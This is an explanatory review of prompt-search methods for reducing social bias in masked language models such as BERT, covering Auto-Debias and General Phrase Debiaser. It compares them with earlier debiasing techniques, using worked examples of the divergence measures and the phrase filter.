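# Automatic discovery of bias-triggering prompts for debiasing masked language models

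## How a fill-in-the-blank prompt exposes a stereotype

A masked language model is a program that predicts words missing from a sentence. Its predictions can change with the gender or race of the person named in the sentence, and many of these changes follow social stereotypes. Automatic discovery of bias-triggering prompts is a way to find and reduce such changes. A search program looks for short texts, called prompts, on which the model's predictions differ most between groups, and further training then makes those predictions more similar. *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) applied this idea to single words such as "manager" and "receptionist". *General Phrase Debiaser* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to phrases such as "mathematical theory" and "dance art", most of which came from Wikipedia.

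### Masked language models

Google's BERT is the standard example of a masked language model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words of English, 800 million from books and the rest from Wikipedia. The training procedure chose 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and BERT had to predict each one from the surrounding text. A mask symbol replaced the chosen token 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the procedure substituted a random token or left the original in place, because the mask symbol does not occur in the ordinary text the model handles later.

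Hiding the word lets the model use the context on both sides. In "The nurse finished [blank] shift", BERT uses both "nurse" and "shift", whereas a GPT-type model, which predicts each word from the words before it, can use only "The nurse finished".

BERT's vocabulary contains 30,000 tokens. For each blank the network computes one score per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If x is a prompt and c is the word for a person that fills its slot, the probability of a word v in the blank is

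p(v | x(c)) = exp(s(v | x(c))) / Σ exp(s(v′ | x(c)))

where s is the score and the sum runs over every token v′ in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of just two words, scores of 2 and 1 would give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the differences between scores matter.

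Several later models keep BERT's basic design. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes three of them. RoBERTa trains on more text and longer sequences, and chooses the hidden words anew on each pass through the data. ALBERT reduces its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by using the same ones in more than one layer. DistilBERT is a smaller network that learns to imitate BERT. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) used a 6-layer version of DistilBERT and 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

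All of these models are small by current standards (the base version of BERT has 110 million parameters), but they are still widely used. The model-sharing company Hugging Face recorded about 3.2 million downloads in one month on its *BERT base model (cased)* page alone. People use such models mainly as a starting point for other systems, such as sentiment classifiers. Gandhi and colleagues give this as a reason to study the models' biases, since the later system works directly with the representations that BERT produces.

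### Group words and stereotype words

Guo and colleagues open with the prompt "The man/woman had a job as [blank]". BERT fills the blank with "manager" for the man and "receptionist" for the woman. Hugging Face gives the actual probabilities for a similar pair of sentences, using the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters:

| Rank | "The man worked as a [blank]" | "The woman worked as a [blank]" |
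|---|---|---|
| 1 | lawyer, 0.048 | nurse, 0.169 |
| 2 | waiter, 0.037 | waitress, 0.150 |
| 3 | cop, 0.036 | maid, 0.056 |
| 4 | detective, 0.031 | housekeeper, 0.048 |
| 5 | doctor, 0.027 | cook, 0.030 |

Only one job appears on both lists, as "waiter" for the man and "waitress" for the woman. The top five jobs take up about 18% of the total probability for the man and about 45% for the woman, so the model's predictions are concentrated on a narrower range of work when the sentence mentions a woman. Comparing only the top answers would miss this difference, which is one reason to compare whole distributions.

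A fill-in-the-blank prompt has a slot for a group word and a blank for the model to fill. Group words name social groups and come in matched sets, such as he/she, man/woman or, for religion, Judaism/Christianity/Islam. Stereotype words, such as "manager" and "receptionist", are those whose probability should stay the same whichever group word appears. A stereotype phrase is the multi-word equivalent.

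The original papers use "target" and "attribute" in opposite ways. Guo and colleagues call he/she "target concepts" and manager/receptionist "attribute words". Kaneko and Bollegala call he/she "attribute words" and occupations "target words". Shi and colleagues, who took their gender list from Kaneko and Bollegala, also call he/she "attribute words", although their method builds on Auto-Debias.

### When the predictions ought to match

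The prompt-search methods are based on the criterion that a fair model's prediction for the blank should not depend on which group the sentence names. In symbols, p(v | x(he)) should equal p(v | x(she)) for every stereotype word v, and likewise for every other matched set of group words.

Guo and colleagues take the criterion from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019). That paper studied programs that score online comments for toxicity or sentiment, and it swapped the names of famous people in otherwise identical sentences. A toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" a score of 0.69, though both express the same feeling. Auto-Debias applies the criterion to groups rather than named individuals, and to a distribution over words rather than a single score.

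Occupations fit the criterion well. Nothing in "She had a job as [blank]" indicates what the job is, and a system that sorts job applications or resolves pronouns could do harm by filling the gap with a stereotype. More women than men work as nurses, but a model that reproduced the true proportions would still fail, because the criterion is a norm rather than a description of the labour market.

Prompts about pregnancy are an exception to the demand for parity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, give the example "The child is generally given birth by [mom/dad]". A model that assigned equal probability to both answers would meet that demand but get the fact wrong. Prabhakaran and colleagues had already conceded a similar exception for names, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should receive different sentiment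 scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* calls such exceptions "asymmetric counterfactuals".

The example in that 2018 paper is a harmless comment that mentions "black power", which is more likely to become toxic when "white power" replaces that phrase. Prabhakaran and colleagues addressed this problem by averaging over many varied sentences, where a few legitimate differences matter less. Averaging suits measurement better than training, because a training objective acts on each prompt it receives.

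Debiasing can change a model's predictions about facts as well as stereotypes. Chen and colleagues compiled commonsense facts about social groups, drafted by GPT-4 and checked by people, and counted how often a debiased model gave the same prediction as the original. After Auto-Debias, BERT kept 58.33% of its predictions on the gender facts and 50.00% on the race facts, the lowest figures among the eleven debiasing methods compared. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their measure counts every changed prediction as a loss, but the gap is large, with their method keeping 95.83% and 89.58%. *GKnow*, a 2026 study, connects this problem to earlier findings that gender bias and factual gender are entangled in a model's internal representations, so removing one can damage the other.

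*DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests this distinction with 2,506 sentences, divided into a gender-neutral set, where male and female words should be about equally likely in the blank, and a gender-specific set, where the context determines the answer. A model must do well on both sets to get a high combined score. The best model scored 70.01 out of 100, compared with 93.85 for a human annotator. DistilBERT looked much fairer than BERT on the neutral sentences, but its score on the gender-specific ones was more than a quarter lower than BERT's. It was also worse at filling blanks in general. On the gender-specific sentences, its first choice was a gendered word of any kind 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT. A model can therefore treat male and female words equally simply because it has lost information.

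Prompt-search methods deal with legitimate differences mainly by choosing which words to compare. A list of stereotype words that includes "manager" but not "pregnant" keeps "pregnant" out of the comparison. Guo and colleagues call careful selection crucial for this reason, and admit that good lists are hard to obtain.

### Measuring the difference

To search for bias, a program needs a single number for how far two distributions differ. The usual starting point is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KLD), which for distributions p and q is

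KLD(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

with the sum running over the words v under comparison. It is zero when p and q are identical. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, which is awkward when neither group should serve as the standard for the other, and it becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to a word that p allows.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of them all. For m groups with distributions p₁ to pₘ,

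JSD(p₁, …, pₘ) = (1/m) Σ KLD(pᵢ ‖ M), where M = (p₁ + … + pₘ)/m

Suppose that "manager" and "receptionist" are the only stereotype words. With "he" in the prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2; with "she", 0.3 and 0.7. The average distribution M is then 0.55 and 0.45, and with natural logarithms the calculation runs:

- for "he", 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.55) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) ≈ 0.138
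- for "she", 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.55) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.45) ≈ 0.127

The JSD is the mean of the two, about 0.13 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For two groups, its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, which would mean that the groups had no likely words in common.

If "he" instead gives 0.55 and 0.45 while "she" gives 0.5 and 0.5, the JSD drops to about 0.001. The gap in the probability of "manager" shrinks tenfold, from 0.5 to 0.05, but the JSD shrinks roughly a hundredfold. Large disagreements therefore count disproportionately, which is useful when searching for the worst prompts.

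A low JSD means only that the model's predictions are similar for both groups. If the model made the same predictions for both, with "receptionist" at a probability of 0.99, the JSD would be zero, however odd that prediction was. A high JSD does not show which group the stereotype favours, because swapping the figures for "he" and "she" leaves the JSD unchanged.

### From one prompt to many

A researcher could write prompts like "She had a job as [blank]" by hand and train the model on them. Guo and colleagues object that writing many prompts takes a lot of work and that models are highly sensitive to the wording.

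The second objection is easy to check on the version of BERT that ignores capital letters. For "The man worked as a [blank]", Hugging Face's *BERT base model (uncased)* lists carpenter, waiter, barber, mechanic and salesman as the five likeliest answers. For "This man works as a [blank]", Hugging Face's *Bias and limitations* lists lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic. Changing "The" to "This" and the verb to the present tense moves "lawyer" from outside the top five to first place. The answers for a woman change less, with "nurse" and "waitress" leading both times. Someone who tested only one wording could easily misjudge the size of the bias, and training on that wording might not reduce the bias in others.

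Automatic methods start from lists of group words and stereotype words, or from phrases that a program collects from Wikipedia. A beam search then builds prompts word by word, keeping only the candidates with the highest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) at each length. Fine-tuning trains the model further, using an equalizing loss to lower the JSD on those prompts. Researchers then run benchmarks to check whether the bias has fallen and whether the model can still handle ordinary language tasks.

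## How earlier debiasing techniques work and what prompt search changes

Researchers had several ways of reducing bias in masked language models before Auto-Debias appeared in 2022. Some techniques change the training text or settings, some edit the vectors the model computes, and one adjusts the model's output. Most rely on an external corpus, a collection of sentences separate from the model. Guo and colleagues presented prompt search mainly as a way to reduce bias without an external corpus.

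### Balancing the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is the simplest of the earlier techniques, and several others borrow from it. A program finds words in a corpus that refer to social groups and replaces each with its counterpart. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) gives the example of changing "he" to "she" in "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe". The program usually keeps the original sentence alongside the new one, so that "doctor" appears equally often with both pronouns. The model then trains on the balanced corpus as usual.

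Swapping becomes harder with more than two groups. In a sentence that compares a church with a mosque, replacing both words with "synagogue" would remove the comparison. Changing "church" to "mosque" but "Christian" to "Jewish" in the same sentence would mix two religions. *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) avoids both errors by reassigning whole groups, so that each group in the sentence stays the same or becomes one other group, and no two groups become the same one. A sentence that mentions two of three religions then has five possible new versions, and the program samples two of them.

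Grammar is another difficulty. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of Maltese and English models, used a script that altered 17.4% of the sentences in its data. Some grammatical errors remained because Maltese is grammatically gendered, so changing one word can require changing others.

A more basic objection, from Li, Du and colleagues (2023) in *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, is that the two sentences in a CDA pair are nearly identical, so a model can easily learn to treat them alike and still perform badly on harder sentences. Their method makes the pairs less alike before training on them. Auto-Debias takes a similar approach by searching for bias-triggering prompts.

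### Increasing dropout

Dropout is a standard training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. BERT normally uses a rate of 10% for its attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, and for its hidden activations, the values that pass between layers. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised the rates to 15% and 20% in the large version of BERT.

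They hypothesized that interrupting the attention mechanism stops the model from learning unwanted associations between words. In "The nurse finished [blank] shift", for instance, the connection from "nurse" to the blank would be missing more often during training, giving the model fewer chances to learn that "nurse" predicts "her". But dropout is random and does not single out connections that involve gender. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) notes that a model may fail to learn desirable associations for the same reason.

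Guo and colleagues class CDA and dropout as pretraining methods, and they object that augmenting a pretraining corpus takes a lot of resources. That is true when training a model from scratch, but both techniques can also be applied as additional training for an already pretrained model, as Meade and colleagues did. Xie and Lukasiewicz reduced the resources needed for CDA further by training on a 20% sample of their augmented Wikipedia text with a single graphics card. In one version, they froze BERT's own parameters and trained small added modules, called adapters, with a total of 304,320 parameters, less than 0.3% of the number in BERT. The objection to CDA is therefore weaker now that debiasing doesn't require repeating all of pretraining.

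### Removing gender from representations

BERT represents a sentence as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version. If the vectors for "The boy is coding" and "The girl is coding" differ in roughly the same way as those for other male and female versions of a sentence, a program can estimate the shared difference and subtract it. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this in 2016 for word embeddings, which give every word one fixed vector. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole sentences with a method called Sent-Debias.

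Sent-Debias starts with ten pairs of gender words, from man/woman to John/Mary. The program finds sentences containing these words in Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit posts, dialogue from the television series *Friends* and transcripts of spoken reviews. It swaps the group word in each sentence, as in CDA, and BERT turns both versions into vectors. Principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, then estimates a few directions that carry gender. If these directions are v₁ to vₖ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the debiased version of a sentence vector h is

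ĥ = h − Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

where ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results.

Suppose each vector had two numbers instead of 768, the gender direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the sentence vector was (2, 1). Their inner product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the program subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from the sentence vector. This leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose inner product with the gender direction is zero, so it has no component in that direction.

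Ideally the program would leave sentences such as "she gave birth to me" unchanged. Liang and colleagues could not find a reliable way to separate such sentences from neutral ones, so they applied the subtraction to every sentence. They also had to re-estimate the gender directions each time they fine-tuned BERT for a new task, because fine-tuning changes the vectors.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) instead finds the directions with a linear classifier. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues train the classifier to predict a protected property, such as gender, from the vectors. They then project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on its prediction. For their version of INLP, Meade and colleagues trained the classifier on Wikipedia sentences labeled as containing a male word, a female word or no gendered word.

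One projection is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the gender information. One direction might separate "he" from "she" while another separates "father" from "mother", so a new classifier could still use the second after INLP removes the first. INLP therefore trains another classifier on the projected vectors and repeats the process. With a two-way label, each round removes one dimension, so BERT's 768 dimensions become 767, then 766. The aim is to leave nothing that a linear classifier can use, though a more complex classifier might still recover gender.

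FairFil, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2021, passes BERT's sentence vectors through a small additional network called a filter. Li and colleagues describe its training data as sentence pairs with opposite group words, which again resembles CDA. Contrastive learning trains the filter to pull the vectors of matching sentences together and push those of unrelated sentences apart. For example, the filter should give "His lecture was long" and "Her lecture was long" similar vectors, and "The soup was cold" a very different one. If it only had to pull matching sentences together, it could succeed by giving every sentence the same vector.

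Sent-Debias, INLP and FairFil all leave BERT's own parameters unchanged. Guo and colleagues therefore call Sent-Debias and FairFil post-hoc methods, and argue that such methods do not reduce the biases inside the model. The objection matters most when someone trains the model further. Gandhi and colleagues make the related point that removing a direction from the representations, as Sent-Debias and INLP do, may not keep bias out of a later system that fine-tunes the model.

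### Fine-tuning with a debiasing loss

Fine-tuning methods change the model's parameters directly. They train the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour.

Kaneko and Bollegala's 2021 method, which later papers call Context-Debias, encourages the vectors of stereotype words to be orthogonal to those of gendered group words, meaning that their inner product is zero. If the vector for "she" were (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" in some sentence were (0.5, 0.9), their inner product would be 0.5, and training would push the first number in the "nurse" vector towards zero. The method's purpose is similar to that of Sent-Debias, but BERT learns to produce vectors that carry less gender information, so nothing has to be subtracted afterwards.

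DebiasBERT, introduced by Garimella and colleagues in 2021, uses an equalizing loss whose purpose, according to Guo and colleagues, is to equalize the associations of gender-specific words. For example, the model should associate "intelligent" as strongly with "she" as with "he". Auto-Debias also uses an equalizing loss, but it is based on the JSD and applies to the prompts that the search has found. Context-Debias and DebiasBERT both get their sentences by searching an external corpus for group words or stereotype words.

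### Suppressing biased output

Self-Debias, a 2021 method by Schick, Udupa and Schütze, requires no training. It puts a short description of the unwanted behaviour in front of the text, such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender," and records which words the model then assigns high probabilities. It then runs the model without the description and scales down the probabilities of those words. For example, if the description makes "maid" a likely answer for "The woman worked as a [blank]", the method lowers the probability of "maid" in the prediction made without the description.

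This method depends on the model's ability to recognise bias when prompted with a description of it. It also adds computation to every prediction, and in Xie and Lukasiewicz's tests the description took up 32 of the 512 tokens that BERT can process at once. Its main limitation for masked language models is that it leaves their parameters and representations unchanged. Meade and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot help with tasks such as sentiment classification, which use BERT's representations rather than its predictions for masked words.

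### Which techniques are still in use

All of these techniques date from 2021 or earlier, but researchers still use some as baselines to compare new methods against. In 2025, *From Measurement to Mitigation* ran increased dropout, CDA, and GuiDebias, a fine-tuning method from 2023. Researchers are still extending CDA, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

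In 2026, Gandhi and colleagues described CDA, INLP and Sent-Debias as background but compared their own method with the newer Auto-Debias, Causal-Debias, PCGU and FineDeb. Auto-Debias has thus become one of the standard methods that newer work tries to improve on. Causal-Debias finds sentences that show gender bias, creates counterexamples by swapping group words, and trains the model to break the links between gender and its predictions. PCGU compares how the model's parameters would change if "his" or "her" were the answer in a sentence such as "The surgeon could not operate on [blank] patient". It then updates only the groups of parameters for which the two changes differ most.

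### What each technique requires

The table compares the earlier techniques with the two main prompt-search methods. "Text needed" means text required for debiasing, beyond the model's original training data.

| Technique | Text needed | Supplied by hand | What changes | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | Sentences with group words | Group words | Model parameters | Pretraining or additional training |
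| Increased dropout | Ordinary sentences | Dropout rates | Model parameters | Pretraining or additional training |
| Sent-Debias | Sentences with group words | Group words | Sentence vectors | After training |
| INLP | Sentences with and without group words | Group words | Representations | After training |
| FairFil | Sentences with group words | Group words | Sentence vectors, through a filter | After training |
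| Context-Debias | Sentences with group words or stereotype words | Group words and stereotype words | Model parameters | Fine-tuning |
| DebiasBERT | Sentences with group words or stereotype words | Word lists | Model parameters | Fine-tuning |
| Self-Debias | None | A description of each bias | Output probabilities | During prediction |
| Auto-Debias | No sentences, but a word-frequency list from Wikipedia | Group words and stereotype words | Model parameters | Fine-tuning |
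| General Phrase Debiaser | Linked phrases and a word-frequency list from Wikipedia | Group words, topic words and a list of careers | Model parameters | Fine-tuning |

Auto-Debias is closest to Context-Debias and DebiasBERT. All three fine-tune the model's parameters using word lists. The main difference is that Auto-Debias generates its own prompts, while the other two take sentences from a corpus.

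### The argument against external corpora

Guo and colleagues argue that the results of debiasing with a corpus depend on the corpus, since some corpora reduce a model's bias while others introduce new biases. They attribute this to poor coverage, because a corpus may not contain the sentences in which the model's biases would appear. If a model strongly associates surgeons with men but the corpus hardly mentions surgeons, CDA has little to correct. They add that researchers lack a good way to measure the bias in a corpus, which makes it hard to choose a suitable one in advance.

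Guo and colleagues cite Garimella and colleagues and the Sent-Debias paper for the claim that results vary and that some corpora add bias. The Sent-Debias paper supports only part of this claim. Liang and colleagues divided 13,750 Wikipedia sentences into five equal parts and ran their method on every combination of the parts. The average measured bias fell and the results varied less as the number of sentences increased, although for one version of BERT the improvement soon levelled off. They then fixed the number of sentences at 1,080 and drew them from one to four sources. Measured bias again tended to fall as the number of sources increased.

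These experiments confirm that the choice of corpus affects the result. They suggest using a larger and more varied corpus, not doing without one, and they do not show that a corpus can introduce a new bias. In one of the six gender tests on the original BERT, Sent-Debias turned a weak association into a stronger one in the opposite direction, but Liang and colleagues did not trace this to their corpus.

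They also warn that ordinary fine-tuning, for tasks such as sentiment classification, can amplify bias if the data are skewed. That is a separate issue from the choice of a debiasing corpus, and their example is doubtful. They cite a rise in a religious bias score, but by their own definition a score of 1 indicates the least bias, and the rise brought the score closer to 1. The claim that debiasing corpora introduce new biases therefore depends on Garimella and colleagues' results.

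Guo and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that existing methods work poorly beyond gender and tend to damage a model's language ability. Meade and colleagues compared five techniques and reached much the same conclusions, except that they found little effect on language-understanding tasks.

Guo and colleagues suggest that CDA and corpus-based fine-tuning may be less effective for racial bias because "black" and "white" often refer to things other than people. A program that searches a corpus for these words will also find sentences about cars or paint. Prompt search does not clearly solve this problem, because it keeps whichever prompts produce the largest differences, whether or not they make clear that "black" refers to a person.

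### Does prompt search avoid an external corpus?

Auto-Debias uses no sentences from outside the model to find or correct bias, but it still needs a list of group words, a list of stereotype words and a vocabulary from which to build prompts.

Guo and colleagues limit the search to the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia because BERT's own vocabulary includes punctuation marks, word fragments and items with no clear meaning. Unlike a corpus, a frequency list does not show which words occur together, so it cannot directly transmit a stereotype such as the association of nurses with women. However, it excludes rare words from the prompts, even those that would reveal a strong bias.

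The other two lists matter more. Guo and colleagues took the gender lists from Kaneko and Bollegala and the racial lists from a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues, and they describe both as hand-curated. But in their conclusion they suggest that their method may be more objective than earlier ones that rely on handmade lists of stereotype words. Auto-Debias relies on such lists just as much as Context-Debias does, since the two methods use the same ones for gender.

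The lists also limit which biases the search can find. If "caregiver" is missing from the list of stereotype words, a prompt does not score higher for making "caregiver" much more likely for women than for men. Guo and colleagues criticise external corpora for leaving some biases uncovered, but a short word list can have the same weakness. They acknowledge in their discussion that existing lists have limited coverage and that lists for groups defined by education, literacy or income are still missing.

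General Phrase Debiaser depends more on outside text. Shi and colleagues criticise earlier methods for relying on external human-written corpora, but they take most of their phrases from the hyperlinks in Wikipedia pages. A person must also choose the topics and give examples of each, and the career terms come from earlier work. Their program uses Wikipedia to choose which phrases to test, whereas CDA and Context-Debias use a corpus for the sentences around the words. Both approaches depend on what Wikipedia's editors chose to write about.

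Gandhi and colleagues object to word lists because someone has to know in advance which bias to look for and write a list for it, which becomes impractical as the number of biases grows. Instead of using a separate word list for each bias, their method, RobustDebias, trains on HolisticBias, a dataset with about 450,000 sentence templates and 594 descriptive terms in 13 categories such as age, religion and nationality. People still choose which biases and terms to cover, but they do so when building the dataset, which also counts as an external corpus.

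Guo and colleagues called debiasing without a corpus an open research gap in 2022, but Self-Debias had done it a year earlier using only a written description. Auto-Debias added a way to change the model's parameters without a corpus, so that later systems built on the model's representations could benefit too.

### What is left of the difference

Prompt search relies on the same swap as CDA. "He had a job as [blank]" and "She had a job as [blank]" form a counterfactual pair, so Li and colleagues describe the word lists as the training corpus of Auto-Debias. CDA takes the words around the swap from text people have written, whereas Auto-Debias searches for words that make the predictions of the model being debiased differ between the two sentences.

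Prompt search removes the need to collect a corpus, check its quality or repair the grammar of swapped sentences. Guo and colleagues also run a new search for each model, so the prompts fit that model, whereas a fixed corpus gives BERT and ALBERT the same sentences even if their biases differ. A search may also find a bias that appears only in an unusual context, as long as its vocabulary includes the necessary words.

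The disadvantage is that the prompts are not natural sentences. Ordinary CDA keeps training the model to predict words in real text, so the model still learns from how people use words such as "manager" and "she". Auto-Debias trains on word sequences that nobody would write, with a loss that rewards equal predictions whether or not they are correct.

The quality of the word lists matters even more because there is no corpus to provide other context. Guo and colleagues suggest using the model to help write these lists, though they left this idea for future work. For example, a researcher could give it the prompt "the man/woman has a job as [blank]" and collect the job titles it predicts.

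## Choosing group words and mining stereotypical phrases

Guo and colleagues took their group words and stereotype words from earlier research. Shi and colleagues also reused existing group words, but wrote a program to collect stereotype phrases about math, art and science.

### Where the word lists come from

Auto-Debias took its gender lists from Kaneko and Bollegala, but most of the words are older. Kaneko and Bollegala took their masculine and feminine words from a 2018 paper by Zhao and colleagues, and their stereotype words from their own earlier paper, *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019). That paper used 223 masculine words, 223 feminine words and a stereotype list of 166 professions, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had compiled in 2016. The occupations that Guo and colleagues used to debias BERT therefore seem to come from a study of word embeddings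 published two years before BERT.

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, compiled the racial lists from research on stereotypes of African Americans, Asian Americans and Caucasians. The sources for African Americans include a paper on criminal stereotypes and another on how teenagers use music. The only two sources for Caucasians are a study of stereotypes about managers and Jim Goad's book *The Redneck Manifesto*. Manzini and colleagues warn that their lists rely on data from the United States and may not suit other countries, and that some of the words may be subjective.

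Guo and colleagues add that the right words depend on what the model will be used for, and that lists are still missing for intersectional biases, which affect people who belong to two or more groups. For example, a stereotype about black women may be missing from both a list about women and a list about black people. Prompts that compare "black woman" with "white woman" are also difficult, because they need a phrase in the group-word slot, which Auto-Debias fills with a single token.

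Longer lists would cover more stereotypes, but Guo and colleagues observed that training with more group words made a model fairer and also damaged its language ability.

### Why single words are not enough

An Auto-Debias prompt contains one blank, which BERT fills with a single token. "Manager" can be an answer because it is one token, but "mathematical theory" cannot because it needs at least two.

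Adding "theory" to the list of stereotype words would not solve the problem. Suppose a model gives "mathematical theory" a probability of 0.06 and "music theory" 0.02 after "he", and the probabilities are reversed after "she". The total is 0.08 in both cases, so a program that compared only the total probability of "theory" phrases would find no difference between the groups, even though the probability of each phrase changes with the pronoun.

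Shi and colleagues argue that this limitation matters most for academic subjects, where many of the relevant terms are phrases. Their method, General Phrase Debiaser, puts several blanks in a row and combines the model's scores for them. It still needs a list of phrases to score, and writing one by hand for every subject would take a lot of work, so they begin with a procedure called the phrase filter.

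### How the phrase filter works

The filter starts with hyperlinks from Wikipedia pages. Link text usually names something that has its own article, such as "number theory" or "oil painting", so it provides ready-made phrases. Most of these phrases are irrelevant, and later steps narrow them down.

A person chooses the topics and gives each one several seed words, which are narrower terms within the topic. For math, the seeds might be "algebra" and "geometry". Shi and colleagues chose career, math, art and science. They used the filter only for the last three and took their career terms from Kaneko and Bollegala.

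To compare a phrase with a seed, the program places each of them in 14 sentence templates, such as "this is a \_\_." and "\_\_ is here.", which come from the same benchmark that Shi and colleagues later use to measure bias. The model turns every sentence into a vector, and the program averages the results:

E(x) = (1/14) Σ h(t(x))

Here x is the phrase or seed, t(x) is a template with x in its gap, h is the model's vector for the whole sentence, and the sum runs over the 14 templates. Some templates produce odd sentences, such as "this is a mathematics," so averaging helps by limiting the influence of any single template.

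The program then calculates the cosine similarity between the phrase x and the seed w:

cos(E(x), E(w)) = ⟨E(x), E(w)⟩ / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(w)‖)

The numerator is the inner product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The program keeps a fixed number of phrases, Kₚ, for each seed.

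For example, suppose there are only two templates and each vector has two numbers. If "number theory" produces (0.5, 0.9) in one template and (0.7, 0.7) in the other, its average vector is (0.6, 0.8). Let the seed "algebra" have the average vector (0.8, 0.6) and "geometry" have (0, 1). All three average vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two equals their inner product. The similarity between "number theory" and "algebra" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

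| Phrase | Average vector | Similarity to "algebra" | Similarity to "geometry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| number theory | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| oil painting | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.28 | 0.60 |
| railway station | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | −0.60 |

If Kₚ is 1, the program selects "number theory" for both seeds. If Kₚ is 2, it also selects "railway station" for "algebra" and "oil painting" for "geometry", because it keeps two phrases per seed no matter how low their similarity is. A minimum similarity would prevent this, but Shi and colleagues do not describe one.

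Shi and colleagues write that the program sorts the phrases by cosine similarity in ascending order and takes the top Kₚ, which is probably a mistake. Taken literally, this would keep the least similar phrases, so "algebra" would select "oil painting" and "geometry" would select "railway station". Both the version posted in November 2023 and the later text have this wording.

Elsewhere they say the filter should find phrases similar to the seeds, so the error is more likely in the description than in the method. They may have been thinking of cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity and for which ascending order would be correct. The two are easy to confuse. Manzini and colleagues, for example, write "cos" for the distance. The GitHub profile BingkangShi links to the released code, and anyone reusing the filter should check the sort order there first.

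### Weighted and unweighted lists

A phrase that is close to several seeds enters the list more than once. Shi and colleagues keep these repeats in what they call the weighted list and remove them to make the unweighted list. In the example with Kₚ = 1, "number theory" appears twice in the weighted list and once in the unweighted list.

The program searches for prompts using the unweighted list, which has 624 phrases. Fine-tuning uses the weighted list, so a phrase that appears twice has more influence. It also uses an extended set of group words and phrases, which provides more training examples.

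Shi and colleagues state that the weighted list improves debiasing and cite their main results as evidence. But those results include only one version of General Phrase Debiaser for each model, so they do not compare the two lists. The reported sizes are also puzzling, because the weighted list is said to have "more than 500 phrases". It must have at least 624, since removing repeats cannot make a list longer.

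It is not obvious why repeated phrases should matter more. A phrase gains weight by resembling many seeds, which depends partly on how a person chose the seeds. If the math seeds included "algebra", "linear algebra" and "abstract algebra", phrases about algebra would tend to gain more weight than phrases about statistics, whether or not the model had a stronger gender bias about algebra.

The selection also depends on the model, because Shi and colleagues compute the vectors with the same model they intend to debias. BERT and ALBERT could therefore yield different phrases, but Shi and colleagues give only one total, 624, for the three models they tested.

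### Topics and stereotypes

The filter's main weakness is that it finds phrases about a topic without testing whether they are stereotyped, since no step involves a group word. "Number theory" enters the list because it resembles "algebra", and its connection to gender comes entirely from the assumption that people associate math and science with men and art with women.

That assumption has some support for the topics as a whole. Psychologists have long studied such associations, and Caliskan and colleagues found similar ones in word embeddings in 2017. But a stereotype about a topic need not apply to every phrase within it. "Martial art" might pass a filter for art, and "home economics" might pass one for science, although each phrase usually carries the opposite stereotype from its topic.

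Phrases like these do little harm to training. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) does not depend on which group a phrase favours, so the program can correct a bias in either direction. A phrase with no gender association adds little to the JSD.

Phrases with a legitimate connection to gender are a bigger problem. "Feminist art" is a plausible Wikipedia link and would probably be close to the seeds for art. A model should reasonably give it a somewhat higher probability after "she" than after "he", but fine-tuning would push the two probabilities together. Shi and colleagues do not describe manually checking the phrases that pass their filter.

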